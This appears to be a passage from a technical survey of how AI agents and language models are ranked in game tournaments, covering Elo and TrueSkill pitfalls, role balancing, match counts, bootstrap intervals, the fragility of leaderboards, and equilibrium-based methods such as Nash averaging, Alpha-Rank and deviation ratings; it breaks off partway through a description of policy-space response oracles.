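Some tournaments are too large and change too much for a fixed schedule. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents. A round robin among them would have needed 445,096 pairings. The agents played Colonel Blotto, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the word game Codenames, and Secret Mafia, a hidden-role game for six players.

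From July to October 2025, an open ladder matched whichever agents were in the queue and updated their TrueSkill ratings after each game. The organisers added their own baseline agents to keep waits short, but teams could inflate their ratings by repeatedly beating these weak baselines.

Under Elo, an agent's expected gain per match is K × (*p* − E), where *p* is its true chance of winning and E is the chance that the ratings predict. If the ratings are accurate, *p* equals E and the expected gain is zero, however weak the opponent. Farming a weak baseline for points therefore works only when the agent beats it more often than the ratings predict, for example because it has learned to exploit a fixed weakness. An agent that leads a baseline by 400 points but wins 95% of their matches, instead of the predicted 91%, keeps gaining until its lead reaches about 512 points. The extra points also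 raise it relative to rivals that never found the weakness.

For the final in October and November, the organisers reset the ratings, matched the teams' agents mainly with each other, and kept the baselines' ratings fixed. Each agent had to play at least 30 games of each kind, except Secret Mafia, which required at least 50. Wang and colleagues report that this made farming less attractive, but the pool was now small. They suggest that more than 15 active agents per track would give steadier ratings.

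Raw win rates are a poor measure of skill under adaptive matchmaking, because successful agents get harder opponents. In one Colonel Blotto division, an agent that won 78% of its 162 games was rated 46.0, while one that won 97% of its 31 games was rated 44.5. The ratings' margins of error overlap, so the order of the two agents is uncertain, but ranking by win rate would have put the second agent ahead by 19 percentage points.

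### Balancing the roles

If one role is easier than another, an agent that gets it more often will look stronger than it is. The usual solution is to play every match twice, swapping the roles the second time. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 language models in 50 computer-generated betting games. The two models in a match played each deal twice under the same conditions, once from each seat, so both had the same luck with the cards.

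Two players can't move first equally often if they play an odd number of matches. In the tournament run by Zhou and colleagues, each pair played each game three times, so one player must have moved first at least twice. Moving first is an advantage in both Gomoku and noughts and crosses, so this could decide which of two similar models came out ahead.

Swapping roles treats both agents fairly, but it doesn't remove the effect of the role. Suppose A is 100 Elo points stronger than B, so it would win 64% of matches without a role advantage, and moving first is worth 200 points. A wins 85% when it moves first and 36% when it moves second, for an average of 60%. A large role advantage therefore makes agents look closer in strength than they are. Adding a term for the role to the Bradley-Terry formula corrects this and estimates the size of the advantage.

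Judges can introduce the same effect. Chen, Wan and colleagues found that their judge preferred the first session 56.8% of the time and the second 37.5%, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Each model benefited equally often, so the bias favoured neither, though they interpret the result as a failure of swapping. However, many judgments depended on position and cancelled out, which pulled win rates towards 50%. They then cut the sessions into stages and alternated which model's stage came first, which reduced the split to 47.4% against 46.0%.

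Organisers need enough games to detect a difference between roles before they conclude that roles don't matter. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) tested models in a two-player strategy game where the goal is to destroy the enemy's base. The first player won 24 of 53 decided matches (45%), and Ricci concludes that there is no first-player advantage. But the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 59%, so the data are also consistent with a first-player advantage of more than 60 Elo points.

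How much the role matters depends on the game. Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between the roles in Codenames, but in Secret Mafia agents won more often as mafia than as villagers, doctor or detective. They also published a fixed schedule for later entrants, which rotates each new agent through every seat against a frozen set of opponents. The Secret Mafia schedule has 96 games, which gives the overall win rate a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The agent plays as mafia in only about 32 of those games, so the margin for that role is about 17 points. Ranking agents by role therefore takes several times as many games as ranking them overall.

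### Teams and free-for-alls

Bradley-Terry and Elo need a winner and a loser, so results from contests with more than two players have to be converted into pairwise results. In a free-for-all with a full finishing order, each player counts as beating everyone who finished lower. In a team game, each member of the winning team counts as beating each member of the losing team. If the two mafia players in Secret Mafia beat the other four players, the game becomes eight pairwise results.

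Those eight results come from a single game, and one decision could have changed them all. Treating them as independent can make the margins of error too narrow by a factor of up to 2.8, the square root of eight. The conversion also gives teammates equal credit. Random teams even this out over many games, but after only a few, an agent's rating may be due to its partners.

The scoring rule determines how much of the finishing order a ranking reflects. In the MindGames version of the prisoner's dilemma, the player with the most points received +1 and both others received −1, so finishing a close second counted the same as finishing last. An agent that reliably comes second would rank below one that alternates between first and last. With three players, an average player would also win a third of its games (ignoring ties), not half.

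TrueSkill avoids the conversion to pairs, but it assumes that teammates' skills add up, which fits Secret Mafia poorly. With six new players who each start at 25, the four-player side's total is 50 points higher than the two-player mafia's, and TrueSkill predicts that the larger side has a 98.6% chance of winning, although the mafia actually has the advantage. If all agents are equally strong, TrueSkill can predict an even contest only when their ratings are near zero.

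This may explain why the ten leading agents in the division without a size limit won between 51% and 83% of their Secret Mafia games, yet ended with ratings between −4 and 14, well below where they started. The baselines' fixed ratings could also have contributed. Treating each side as a single player, with a separate term for the role, would avoid the problem.

Many of these games also ended because someone broke the rules. In the division for small models, the winning Secret Mafia agent made an invalid move in only 4 of its 130 games. At least one opponent did so in 129 of them, and in 61 an opponent's error was serious enough to count as a forfeit. Wang and colleagues conclude that this ranking mostly reflects who survived other agents' mistakes. As a rule of thumb, they distrust a ranking as a measure of strategy when more than 30% of games contain errors and the typical failure comes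 before the halfway point. In Colonel Blotto, only 8.5% of games contained errors.

### How many games it takes

The number of games needed rises steeply as two agents get closer in strength. This table shows how many matches are needed to distinguish a win rate from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| True win rate | Elo gap | Matches needed |
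|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 |

Telling two agents apart takes about four times as many matches when the gap between their win rates is half as large. After 200 matches between them, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about 7 percentage points, so an agent that won 55% of the matches could still be the weaker of the two.

At 780 matches per pair, a round robin of ten agents would need about 35,000 matches. It needs fewer if results are additive, because two agents' records against the other eight also help to compare them. For agents of similar strength, the variance of the difference between two ratings (in log-odds) is about 8/(N × *m*), where N is the number of agents and *m* is the number of matches per pair, compared with 4/*m* if only the matches between the two agents are used. With ten agents, the first variance is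 a fifth of the second, so the round robin needs a fifth as many matches per pair, or about 7,000 in total.

By the same calculation, Game Arena's schedule of 100 matches for each pair among eight models could reliably detect a 64% win rate from head-to-head results alone, or 57% from the joint ratings. The 57% figure assumes that ratings are additive, so it doesn't hold if results form cycles.

These counts also assume that each match is one independent result. Counting each game of a best-of-five match separately increases the count but does not necessarily provide five times as much information.

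### Bootstrap intervals and shared scenarios

Most leaderboards calculate their margins of error with a bootstrap. The organisers draw matches at random from those played, allowing repeats, until they have as many as in the original set. They then refit the ratings to this sample. They repeat both steps, usually at least 1,000 times, and the range containing the middle 95% of an agent's ratings gives its margin of error.

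This works if the matches are independent, but matches that share a scenario often aren't. A negotiation case may suit one agent's style, so that the agent does well whenever the case comes up. Suppose 200 matches use 20 cases, with ten matches each, and results within a case have a correlation of 0.2. Dividing 200 by 1 + 9 × 0.2 gives an effective sample of about 71 matches, and the margin grows from 7 percentage points to 12. The bootstrap accounts for this if it draws whole cases, with all their matches, instead of single matches.

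The main PsychePass tournament had 57,600 judgments (4,800 comparisons on 12 criteria), but they were all based on sessions with the same 100 clients. Each counsellor had one session per client, and the judge compared that session with several rivals' sessions. A bootstrap for this tournament should therefore resample clients.

Grouping can also make an interval narrower. In *GENSTRAT*, the two deals in a swapped pair share the same luck, which helps each model once. Shadarevian and colleagues draw whole pairs when computing their intervals, because drawing the deals separately would put that luck back into the margin of error. Their intervals still treat the 50 games as fixed. To see how much the choice of games matters, they refitted the ranking on random sets of 12 games. The typical correlation with the full ranking was 0.94, but in the worst 5% of sets it was 0.78 or lower.

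The bootstrap cannot measure the uncertainty in an unbeaten agent's win rate. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches in *Age of LLM*, so every resample contains only wins and the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. Ricci instead gives an exact binomial interval of 59% to 100%.

### When a few results decide first place

A bootstrap shows how much a ranking varies from one random sample to another, but not whether it depends on a handful of particular results. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of results whose removal changes the top of a Bradley-Terry ranking. Because trying every possible set would take far too long, they estimated how much each result contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones, and refitted the ratings to confirm that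 the order had changed.

Removing 2 of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena's data moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Each result affects the ratings in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the predicted one, so removing a loss that a model had a 95% chance of avoiding helps it far more than removing a loss to an equally rated model.

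| Data | Results removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Men's tennis (ATP) | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

These are worst cases. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In the other data sets, the top model stayed first in every trial. The Chatbot Arena ranking was easier to change because its two leading models, both versions of GPT-4, were practically tied.

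The percentages also make large data sets look more fragile. When two agents play *n* matches, the lead is just significant if the leader has about 1.96√*n* more wins than losses, and removing slightly more than that many of the leader's wins reverses the lead. That margin is 14% of 200 matches but 0.8% of 57,477. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert voters and carefully designed questions made MT-bench more robust. Its smaller size probably helped too, at least when robustness is measured as a percentage.

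Most of this evidence comes from people or models comparing two answers, and some of the suggested remedies, such as asking voters how confident they are, don't apply to games with a clear winner. The sensitivity still applies to such games, since the basketball and tennis data come from real contests and the ratings use the same formula. In cross-play, the most influential results are likely to be upsets, and some upsets will have nothing to do with skill, such as when a strong negotiator loses to a weak one because of a badly formatted offer.

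The schedule also affects how much one upset matters. In a large round robin, each agent plays many matches against opponents at every level. A Swiss or adaptive tournament has few matches between strong and weak agents, so each one has more influence on the estimated gap between them. Tournament organisers, unlike Chatbot Arena's, can replay a suspicious match. They should replay it many times and keep all the results, because replaying only the favourite's defeats would bias the ranking in its favour.

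### Uneven schedules and late entrants

*Age of LLM* shows how a thin, uneven schedule can make a model's rank depend on a single match. By June 2026, its 15 models had played 54 matches, enough to cover at most about half of the 105 possible pairs. Claude Fable 5 ranked fourth after only three matches, with two wins and a loss. It was just above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had played 15 matches, with nine wins, five losses and a draw. One more loss would have dropped Claude Fable 5 to ninth or lower.

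A Bradley-Terry fit can adjust for opponents' strength, and in this case it gave almost the same order, with a correlation of about 0.99. Ricci warns against reading this as confirmation, because the fit estimates opponents' strengths from the same few matches. The top three models' intervals all overlap.

Ricci recommends at least 20 matches per pairing, with the sides swapped. For 15 models that means 2,100 matches, which would cost roughly $3,600 at the prices paid for the first 54 matches. Even then, the result for a single pairing would have a margin of error of 22 percentage points. Ratings fitted to all the matches together could reliably separate models about 80 Elo points apart, as long as the results are additive, meaning that the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often each beats the other.

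Adding models late makes a balanced schedule uneven. *GENSTRAT* began with a round robin of nine models in April and May 2026. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September, but each played only three to five opponents overall and one to three in any one game. The ratings are average margins in chips, adjusted for opponents. The intervals around the newcomers' ratings are about twice as wide as those for most of the original models.

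In one of the *GENSTRAT* games, the newcomers GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash played only GPT-5.4, and both tied with it. They therefore received the same rating as GPT-5.4, +1.75 chips, which was based on its games against the other models.

The same reliance on a few opponents affects the top of the overall ranking, where GPT-6 Astra leads with +0.72 and GPT-5.4 follows with +0.64. The two were practically level over 260 pairs of deals against each other, and GPT-6 Astra was also level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its lead comes mainly from 100 pairs of deals against Claude Fable 5.1, which it beat by 0.84 chips per deal when the ratings predicted 0.27. Without that pairing, and with the other ratings unchanged, GPT-6 Astra would score about +0.63 and share the lead with three other models. More deals against the same four opponents would narrow its interval, but its rating would still depend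 on only those four. Matches against the seven models it has not played would show whether its lead holds against the rest of the pool.

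## Ratings based on equilibrium play

When every entrant in a pool counts equally, adding a copy of one can change how the others rank. Equilibrium ratings avoid this by weighting opponents according to the results. Balduzzi and colleagues derive the weights from an imaginary game in which two people each pick an agent from the pool to play the other's agent. Both want to win, and neither knows the other's pick. The tournament's payoff matrix gives the score for each pair of agents.

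A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, where no player could do better by changing only their own. The choices can be random. In rock-paper-scissors, both players pick each move a third of the time at equilibrium, because an opponent can exploit anyone who favours one move by playing the move that beats it. An agent's equilibrium rating is its average result against the mix of agents that players would pick at equilibrium.

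### Nash averaging

Nash averaging is Balduzzi and colleagues' version of this idea for two-player zero-sum games. In the A-B-C example, again take each payoff to be the win rate minus one half. Picking the same agent every time is a mistake, since each agent loses to one of the others. If the opponent picks A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the expected scores are

- 0.2*b* − 0.1*c* for A
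- 0.2*c* − 0.2*a* for B
- 0.1*a* − 0.2*b* for C

All three scores are zero when *a* = *c* = 2*b*, so the equilibrium mix is 40% A, 20% B and 40% C, and the three agents tie with a rating of zero. Agents in an equilibrium mix always tie, because if one did better against the mix than the others, players would pick it more often.

Someone who picks agents at random in these proportions wins half their matches on average, whichever agent the opponent picks, but always picking the same agent doesn't guarantee this.

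Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds as payoffs instead of win rates. This barely changes the mix in this example, which becomes 40.3% A, 19.3% B and 40.3% C. However, an agent that has never lost to some opponent has infinite log-odds against it, so organisers would have to adjust such results first.

If a clone of C joins, the two copies share C's 40% and everyone's rating stays at zero. Under plain averages, the same clone moved B from second place to first. Adding three clones of A also leaves the ratings unchanged, whereas it put C first under plain averages.

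Clones create more than one equilibrium, because any split of the 40% between the two copies of C works equally well. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, the one that spreads its weight most evenly. They prove that every two-player zero-sum tournament has exactly one such equilibrium, so two organisers with the same payoff matrix will get the same ratings. The rule also gives identical agents equal weight, so each copy of C gets 20%.

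Near-clones have little effect on the ratings in this example. If the new agent matches C except that it beats A 61% of the time instead of 60%, it takes over C's whole share of the mix, but C's rating falls only from zero to −0.004.

An agent's share of the mix is a poor measure of its strength. If A beat B 90% of the time instead of 70%, A's share would fall from 40% to 29% and C's would rise to 57%. A's improvement makes C a better pick, because C beats A. Nash averaging avoids this problem by rating agents on their results against the mix.

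When one agent beats every other, the equilibrium consists of that agent alone. In the earlier example, A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. Elo mistakenly ranks B first, while Nash averaging ranks A first, with a rating of zero compared with −0.05 for both B and C. The drawback is that only results against A count, so B and C tie even though B nearly always beats C.

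### Alpha-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei et al., 2019) rates agents by a model of evolution instead of an equilibrium. Every member of a population starts with the same agent. One member then switches to another agent at random, and members copy one another, favoring whichever agent is doing better. Random switches are so rare that the new agent either takes over or dies out before the next one. An agent's rating is the long-run share of time the population spends using it.

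In a population of *m* members, the chance that a newcomer takes over is

(1 − e^(−α*d*)) / (1 − e^(−*m*α*d*))

Here *d* is the newcomer's payoff against the current agent minus the current agent's payoff against the newcomer, and α sets how strongly members prefer the better agent. If the two are equally good, the chance is 1/*m*.

When α is 1 and the population has 50 members, C takes over from A 18% of the time, while A takes over from B, and B from C, 33% of the time. The population therefore stays with A the longest, so A's rating is 48% and B and C get 26% each. As α increases, any newcomer that beats the current agent becomes almost certain to take over, and all three ratings approach one third, so A's lead depends on the α that the organisers choose.

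Alpha-Rank doesn't solve the clone problem. If a second copy of C joins, the ratings at very high α become 40% for B and 20% each for A and the two copies of C. Either copy of C can now replace a population of A, so that population lasts half as long. The clone puts B first, as it does under plain averages.

Alpha-Rank's main advantage is that it works for games with more than two players, different roles and payoffs that aren't zero-sum. Each role has its own population, and the method rates line-ups, such as one agent as buyer and another as seller. Omidshafiei and colleagues argue that Nash equilibria are a poor basis for rating such games because they are hard to compute, a game may have many of them, and players who learn from experience often cycle between strategies without settling on one. Alpha-Rank takes a reasonable amount of computing per line-up, but the number of line-ups grows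 quickly, and ten agents in a six-player game can form a million of them.

The first two objections matter little in a two-player zero-sum tournament, because standard software finds an equilibrium quickly and the maximum-entropy rule selects one if there are several. They matter more for negotiation, which is usually general-sum.

### Equilibria for more than two players

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extended equilibrium ratings to a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a language model to answer it. The king and the rebel score when a judge prefers their model's answer. The prompt player scores when the judge clearly prefers either answer, which rewards prompts that separate the models. The rebel takes a full loss for picking the same model as the king, which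 stops both from always picking the best one. A model's rating is how much the king would gain by switching to it from the equilibrium. The rating is zero for the best choices and negative for the rest.

The maximum-entropy rule no longer protects against clones in such games. Liu and colleagues show this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, they get 1 and −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if both go straight, each gets −12. There are three equilibria. In the first, each driver swerves with probability 11/12, and in the other two, one driver always swerves and the other never does. The rule selects the first because it has the highest entropy. But if each driver gets a second copy of "straight", a driver who never swerves can randomise between the copies. This raises the entropy of the one-sided equilibria above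 that of the first, so the rule selects a different equilibrium and the ratings change. Bargaining can have the same structure, with "straight" standing for a refusal to concede.

Liu and colleagues solve this with affinity entropy, a measure that counts identical moves as one. Their method starts from choices that are as random as possible by that measure. It then gradually makes the players more sensitive to payoffs, following the solution until it reaches an equilibrium. Adding copies of a move doesn't change the starting point, so it doesn't change the equilibrium the method reaches.

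### An experiment with copied prompts

Liu and colleagues tested their ratings on 17 models and 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a set of questions chosen to separate strong models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pair of answers eight times, four times in each order. Without any copies, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, though a few models moved up or down one or two places. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the top-ranked model, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the test is better evidence about the rating methods than about today's models.

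They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen a long way by 250 copies, but its equilibrium rank stayed first even with 500. Equilibrium ratings based on ordinary entropy did change, so the stability came from affinity entropy rather than from using an equilibrium.

The experiment included copies of prompts but no copies of models, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer fills a pool with versions of one model. The guarantee may not cover that case in this game. The rebel takes a full loss for picking the king's model but not for picking an identical copy under another name, so the copy doesn't count as an exact clone. Organisers could fix this by applying the penalty to copies too.

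The result for exact copies was inevitable, because the method ignores them by design and the added prompts were ones that Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to lose. Liu and colleagues ran a more informative test by adding small random changes to the payoffs of the copied prompts, so the method was no longer guaranteed to ignore them. The equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, even with 1,000 near-copies, while the Elo rankings became steadily more skewed.

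Such a game often has many equilibria, and different ones can give different ratings. Liu and colleagues found 80 in which no player randomises. They also had 128 approximate equilibria with randomised choices, each giving the models different ratings, although 127 of these came from a search for equilibria whose ratings differed as much as possible. They defended the one they selected by calculating how each player would do if the players failed to coordinate on the same equilibrium, and found that it was the least risky of the 128. This is a sensible reason to prefer it, but it is about how cautious players would behave in the imaginary game and doesn't show which model is better.

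### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025) avoids having to select one equilibrium. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, a broader class than Nash equilibria and easier to compute. Such an equilibrium is a list of move combinations, one move per player, with fixed probabilities. If a coordinator drew a combination from the list, no player would gain by opting out before the draw and always playing the same move.

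For each move, the deviation gain is how much a player would gain on average by opting out and playing it. At equilibrium no gain is above zero. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Find the probabilities that make the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
2. Record that gain as the rating of the moves that stop it from going any lower.
3. Hold those ratings fixed and repeat the process for the remaining moves.

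Several sets of probabilities may produce the same gains, but the gains are unique, so it doesn't matter which set the computer finds. Each step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Marris and colleagues prove that clones never change the ratings, and that an agent that does at least as well as another in every situation never ranks below it. In a two-player zero-sum game with a single equilibrium, deviation ratings match Nash averages up to a constant, so A, B and C tie again.

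Marris and colleagues tried the method on language models using August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. They set up a game in which two players each pick a model and a third picks a task that separates the two models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first. Each was strong on a different task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well at generating code, for instance, and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising.

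The choice between a Nash equilibrium and a correlated one can also change the ranking. On the data from the copied-prompt experiment, the correlated version tied three models for first, while the Nash version separated them. Exact copies don't affect either version, so resistance to clones is no basis for deciding which ranking is right.

### Voting methods

Voting theorists have studied clones for decades because similar candidates can split or distort a vote. Their methods apply to tournaments if each match counts as a vote for the winner over the loser. In a free-for-all, the finishing order can serve as a ranked ballot. Because these methods use only the order of results, negotiations scored in dollars and debates scored in points need no common scale.

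The simplest such method gives an agent one point for each rival it beats more often than not, and half a point for each rival it ties with. A, B and C get one point each, so they tie. In the example where A beats both opponents 55% of the time, the method ranks the agents A, B, C, which is arguably better than Elo's order or the Nash average's tie for second. But adding clones can change the ranking, since B gets an extra point for each copy of C.

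Maximal lotteries, a voting method from the 1960s, doesn't have this weakness. It finds a random mix of candidates that no other candidate beats on average, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game based on the margins of victory. If A, B and C play equally many matches per pair, the mix is again 40% A, 20% B and 40% C. To get a full ranking, organisers can remove the top group and repeat the calculation with the rest, much as Czarnecki and colleagues did to find the clusters in their spinning-top study. When A beats both opponents 55% of the time, this procedure ranks A first, B second and C third, which also breaks the tie that Nash averaging leaves.

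| Method | A-B-C example | With a clone of C | A beats both 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | A, B, C | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Nash averaging | All tie | All tie | A, then B and C tie |
| Alpha-Rank, very high α | All tie | B, then A and C tie | A, then B and C tie |
| One point per rival beaten | All tie | B, C, A | A, B, C |
| Repeated maximal lotteries | All tie | All tie | A, B, C |

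According to Marris and colleagues, using only rankings discards the size of each win, so a negotiator who gets $1 more than a rival counts the same as one who gets $1,000 more. Liu and colleagues object that voting methods protect only against copies of candidates. If the prompts are the voters, a hundred copies of a prompt are a hundred votes, and voting theory requires every vote to count. That is a drawback if someone has flooded the test with copies, but an advantage if a prompt appears often because many people need help with it.

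### Werewolf on Game Arena

Google's Kaggle Game Arena ranks models at chess by Elo. In February 2026 it added a Werewolf leaderboard that ranks them by an "Equilibrium Rating". Models play both as villagers and as werewolves, who hide which side they are on. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in the evaluation of 22 January 2026. Kelly leaves the details of how the rating is calculated to a separate post on Kaggle's blog.

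Werewolf suits an equilibrium rating because it has teams, unequal roles and more than two players, none of which Elo handles well. But Nash averaging was designed for two players, so the organisers of a Werewolf leaderboard must decide how to define the payoffs, how to weight the two roles and which equilibrium to use. Users can't interpret the ratings without knowing those decisions. An equilibrium rating measures performance against one particular mix of models, so unlike an Elo lead, it doesn't give a predicted win rate for a match between two models.

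### Are the ties informative?

Equilibrium ratings often produce ties at the top because all agents in the equilibrium mix must tie. Marris and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They argue that if four models are each best at something different, any order among them depends on assumptions about which abilities matter, so it is more honest to group them together. This is a good argument when the agents form a cycle, since adding clones can reverse the order that averages give.

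A tie can mean two different things. Three agents that each win half their matches against each of the others get zero, just as A, B and C do. It makes no difference which of the evenly matched agents someone picks, but the choice among A, B and C matters a lot once the opponent is known. The tie also hides that A's worst result is better than B's or C's, which matters to anyone who has to commit to a single agent. Publishing the payoff matrix beside the ratings would solve both problems.

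### Specialists and noisy results

Adding a single specialist can change other systems' equilibrium ratings more than its win rates would suggest. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, so A's rating is zero and B's is −0.1. A specialist then enters that beats A 51% of the time but loses to B 90% of the time. The equilibrium mix becomes 78% A, 2% B and 20% specialist, and all three tie at zero. If the specialist beat A only 49% of the time, A would be alone at the top and B's rating would return to −0.1.

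B's rating therefore depends on whether the win rate between two other agents is above or below 50%. Distinguishing a 51% win rate from 50% takes nearly 20,000 matches by the usual statistical standards, so chance could easily decide B's rating. Average win rates barely change between the two cases, but their fault here is that they rank B first because it beats the specialist so easily.

The A-B-C example has the same weakness. If A and C played ten matches, C would win four or fewer about 17% of the time, even with a true win rate of 60%. If the other results came out as expected, A would appear to beat both rivals and rank first alone, while B's rating would fall from zero to −0.2. With a hundred matches, the chance that C wins fewer than half falls to about 2%.

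Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump when results change slightly, but they prove that the estimated mix remains nearly safe. For example, if every estimated payoff is within 0.02 of the truth, no opponent can score more than 0.02 against the mix. This guarantee helps someone who plans to use the mix, but it doesn't stabilise the ratings of individual agents. They also mention a smoother approximation to the equilibrium, but it loses the protection against clones.

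For alpha-Rank at very high α, Rowland and colleagues calculated how many matches guarantee an exact ranking. Only the direction of each comparison matters in that limit, so the number depends on the closest one. It is enough for each pairing to have more than

(8*M*² / Δ²) × ln(2*SK*/δ)

matches, where *M* is the largest possible payoff and Δ is the smallest gap between two agents' payoffs against the same opponent. *S* is the number of possible line-ups, *K* is the number of players and δ is the accepted chance of an error. With payoffs between −0.5 and 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, the A-B-C example needs about 1,300 matches per pairing. If the smallest gap were 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would need a hundred times as many.

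These are worst-case guarantees, and an adaptive schedule often needs fewer matches. Rowland and colleagues' algorithm schedules matches only for comparisons that are still uncertain, and it stops when the margins of error no longer overlap. Exact clones have equal payoffs, so the algorithm could keep scheduling matches indefinitely. An organiser who expects clones needs to set a limit on the number of matches.

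Rowland and colleagues also show how to calculate a range for each rating, by searching for the highest and lowest ratings consistent with the margins of error in the payoff matrix. Any equilibrium rating should come with a range like this, because a single number doesn't show whether a small change in the payoffs would make the rating jump. In the specialist example, B's range would include both zero and −0.1 until the organisers had run thousands of matches between A and the specialist.

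### Opponents that nobody meets

The equilibrium mix describes the choices that well-informed, adversarial players would make, which may differ greatly from the opponents people actually face. In the earlier marketplace, where 80% of counterparts were copies of A, C won 56% of its matches and B won 36%. B and C have equal equilibrium ratings, so someone who chose B on that basis would win far fewer matches there than with C.

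Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash averaging "a harsh master" because of its adversarial perspective, and they accept that users may have good reason to disagree with its weights. Those weights also depend on which agents are included. The effect was visible when they applied the method to 54 Atari games and 20 agents, one of them a human. In this version, one player picks agents and the other picks the games that are hardest for them. With the resulting weights, the human tied for first. They concluded in 2018 that programs had not yet surpassed people at Atari, and that the usual average was skewed towards games that programs were good at. Someone who cared equally about all 54 games would have had no reason to accept the new weights.

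Proponents of equilibrium ratings can reply that an equal-weight average doesn't describe real use either. It depends on which models enter or which prompts people submit, and an interested party can influence both. With an equilibrium, organisers who start from the same payoff matrix at least get the same ratings, and adding exact copies of a model doesn't change them. But if the actual mix of opponents is known, organisers can weight opponents by that mix, and the argument for using an equilibrium is much weaker.

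Another argument for equilibrium ratings is that they give developers better incentives. Liu and colleagues simulated developers who kept adding whichever new model got the highest rating. The models increasingly specialised in the skill most common among the prompts under Elo, but improved across several skills under equilibrium ratings. Marris and colleagues repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter of a simulated population of game strategies with random new ones. In a zero-sum game, both average scores and deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium, but in a general-sum game only deviation ratings did.

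Both simulations use simple artificial players, and the first assumes that developers care only about their rank. Judging ratings by closeness to equilibrium also favours equilibrium ratings. Still, the results support using these ratings when developers will train against the leaderboard, because an average rewards developers for getting better at beating whatever is most common in the pool.

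## Populations of opponents and the search for weaknesses

Nash averaging and the other rating methods use only the opponents that entered the tournament. An agent's average against them is a reasonable guide to how it will do against similar opponents, but the agent could do far worse against other kinds. An agent that wins 95% of its matches against fifty rivals could lose every match to a fifty-first, with no sign of this weakness in its record. The only way to find out is to search for such an opponent, usually by training one.

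### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of agent *i* is

*v* − min over all possible opponents *j* of *u*(*i*, *j*)

Here *u*(*i*, *j*) is *i*'s expected result against *j*, and *v* is the value of the game, the result a perfect player can guarantee against anyone. If agents play both roles equally often and a win counts as 1, *v* is 50%. When the roles are kept separate, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average the agent's shortfall across the roles.

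In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 50 percentage points, the maximum, while picking moves at random has an exploitability of zero. In the A-B-C example, A's worst result is 40%, so its exploitability is at least 10 points. The imagined fourth agent that beat A 90% of the time would raise this lower bound to 40 points.

A trained attacker also gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a system is. A successful attacker proves that a weakness exists, but if the attacker fails, a different training method or a larger training budget might still find one.

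Timbers and colleagues measured how much of an agent's exploitability trained attackers could find, using games simple enough to calculate the true value. Their attacker learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, and could consult its opponent's strategy while planning. In Leduc poker, a game with a tiny deck, it found 93% of the true exploitability of another trained agent. In a much larger version of Texas hold'em, it found 99% against a player that moved at random but only 69% against one that always called. An older attacker with hand-written poker rules found 65% against the random player and 99% against the caller. It is therefore worth trying several kinds of attacker and keeping the worst result for the agent being tested.

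A strong opponent isn't necessarily good at exploiting weaknesses. In Leduc poker, an agent computed to be close to equilibrium beat the trained agent by 0.72 points a game, while Timbers and colleagues' exact figures imply that the best possible opponent would have won by about 2.39 points a game. An equilibrium player protects itself and doesn't try to exploit its opponent's mistakes. A pool of excellent, cautious agents can therefore leave a serious weakness undiscovered.

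Exploitability also fails to distinguish a chess program that loses to one brilliant line of play from a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although the first is far better. Timbers and colleagues suggest also recording how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned the search for weaknesses into a loop. They call it policy-space response oracles, where a policy is an agent's complete way of playing and an oracle is any procedure that supplies a best response. The loop has five steps:

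1. Start with a small pool, such as one agent that moves at random, and fill in the payoff matrix by playing matches.
2. Solve the matrix for a mix of agents, for example the equilibrium mix.
3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn from that mix.
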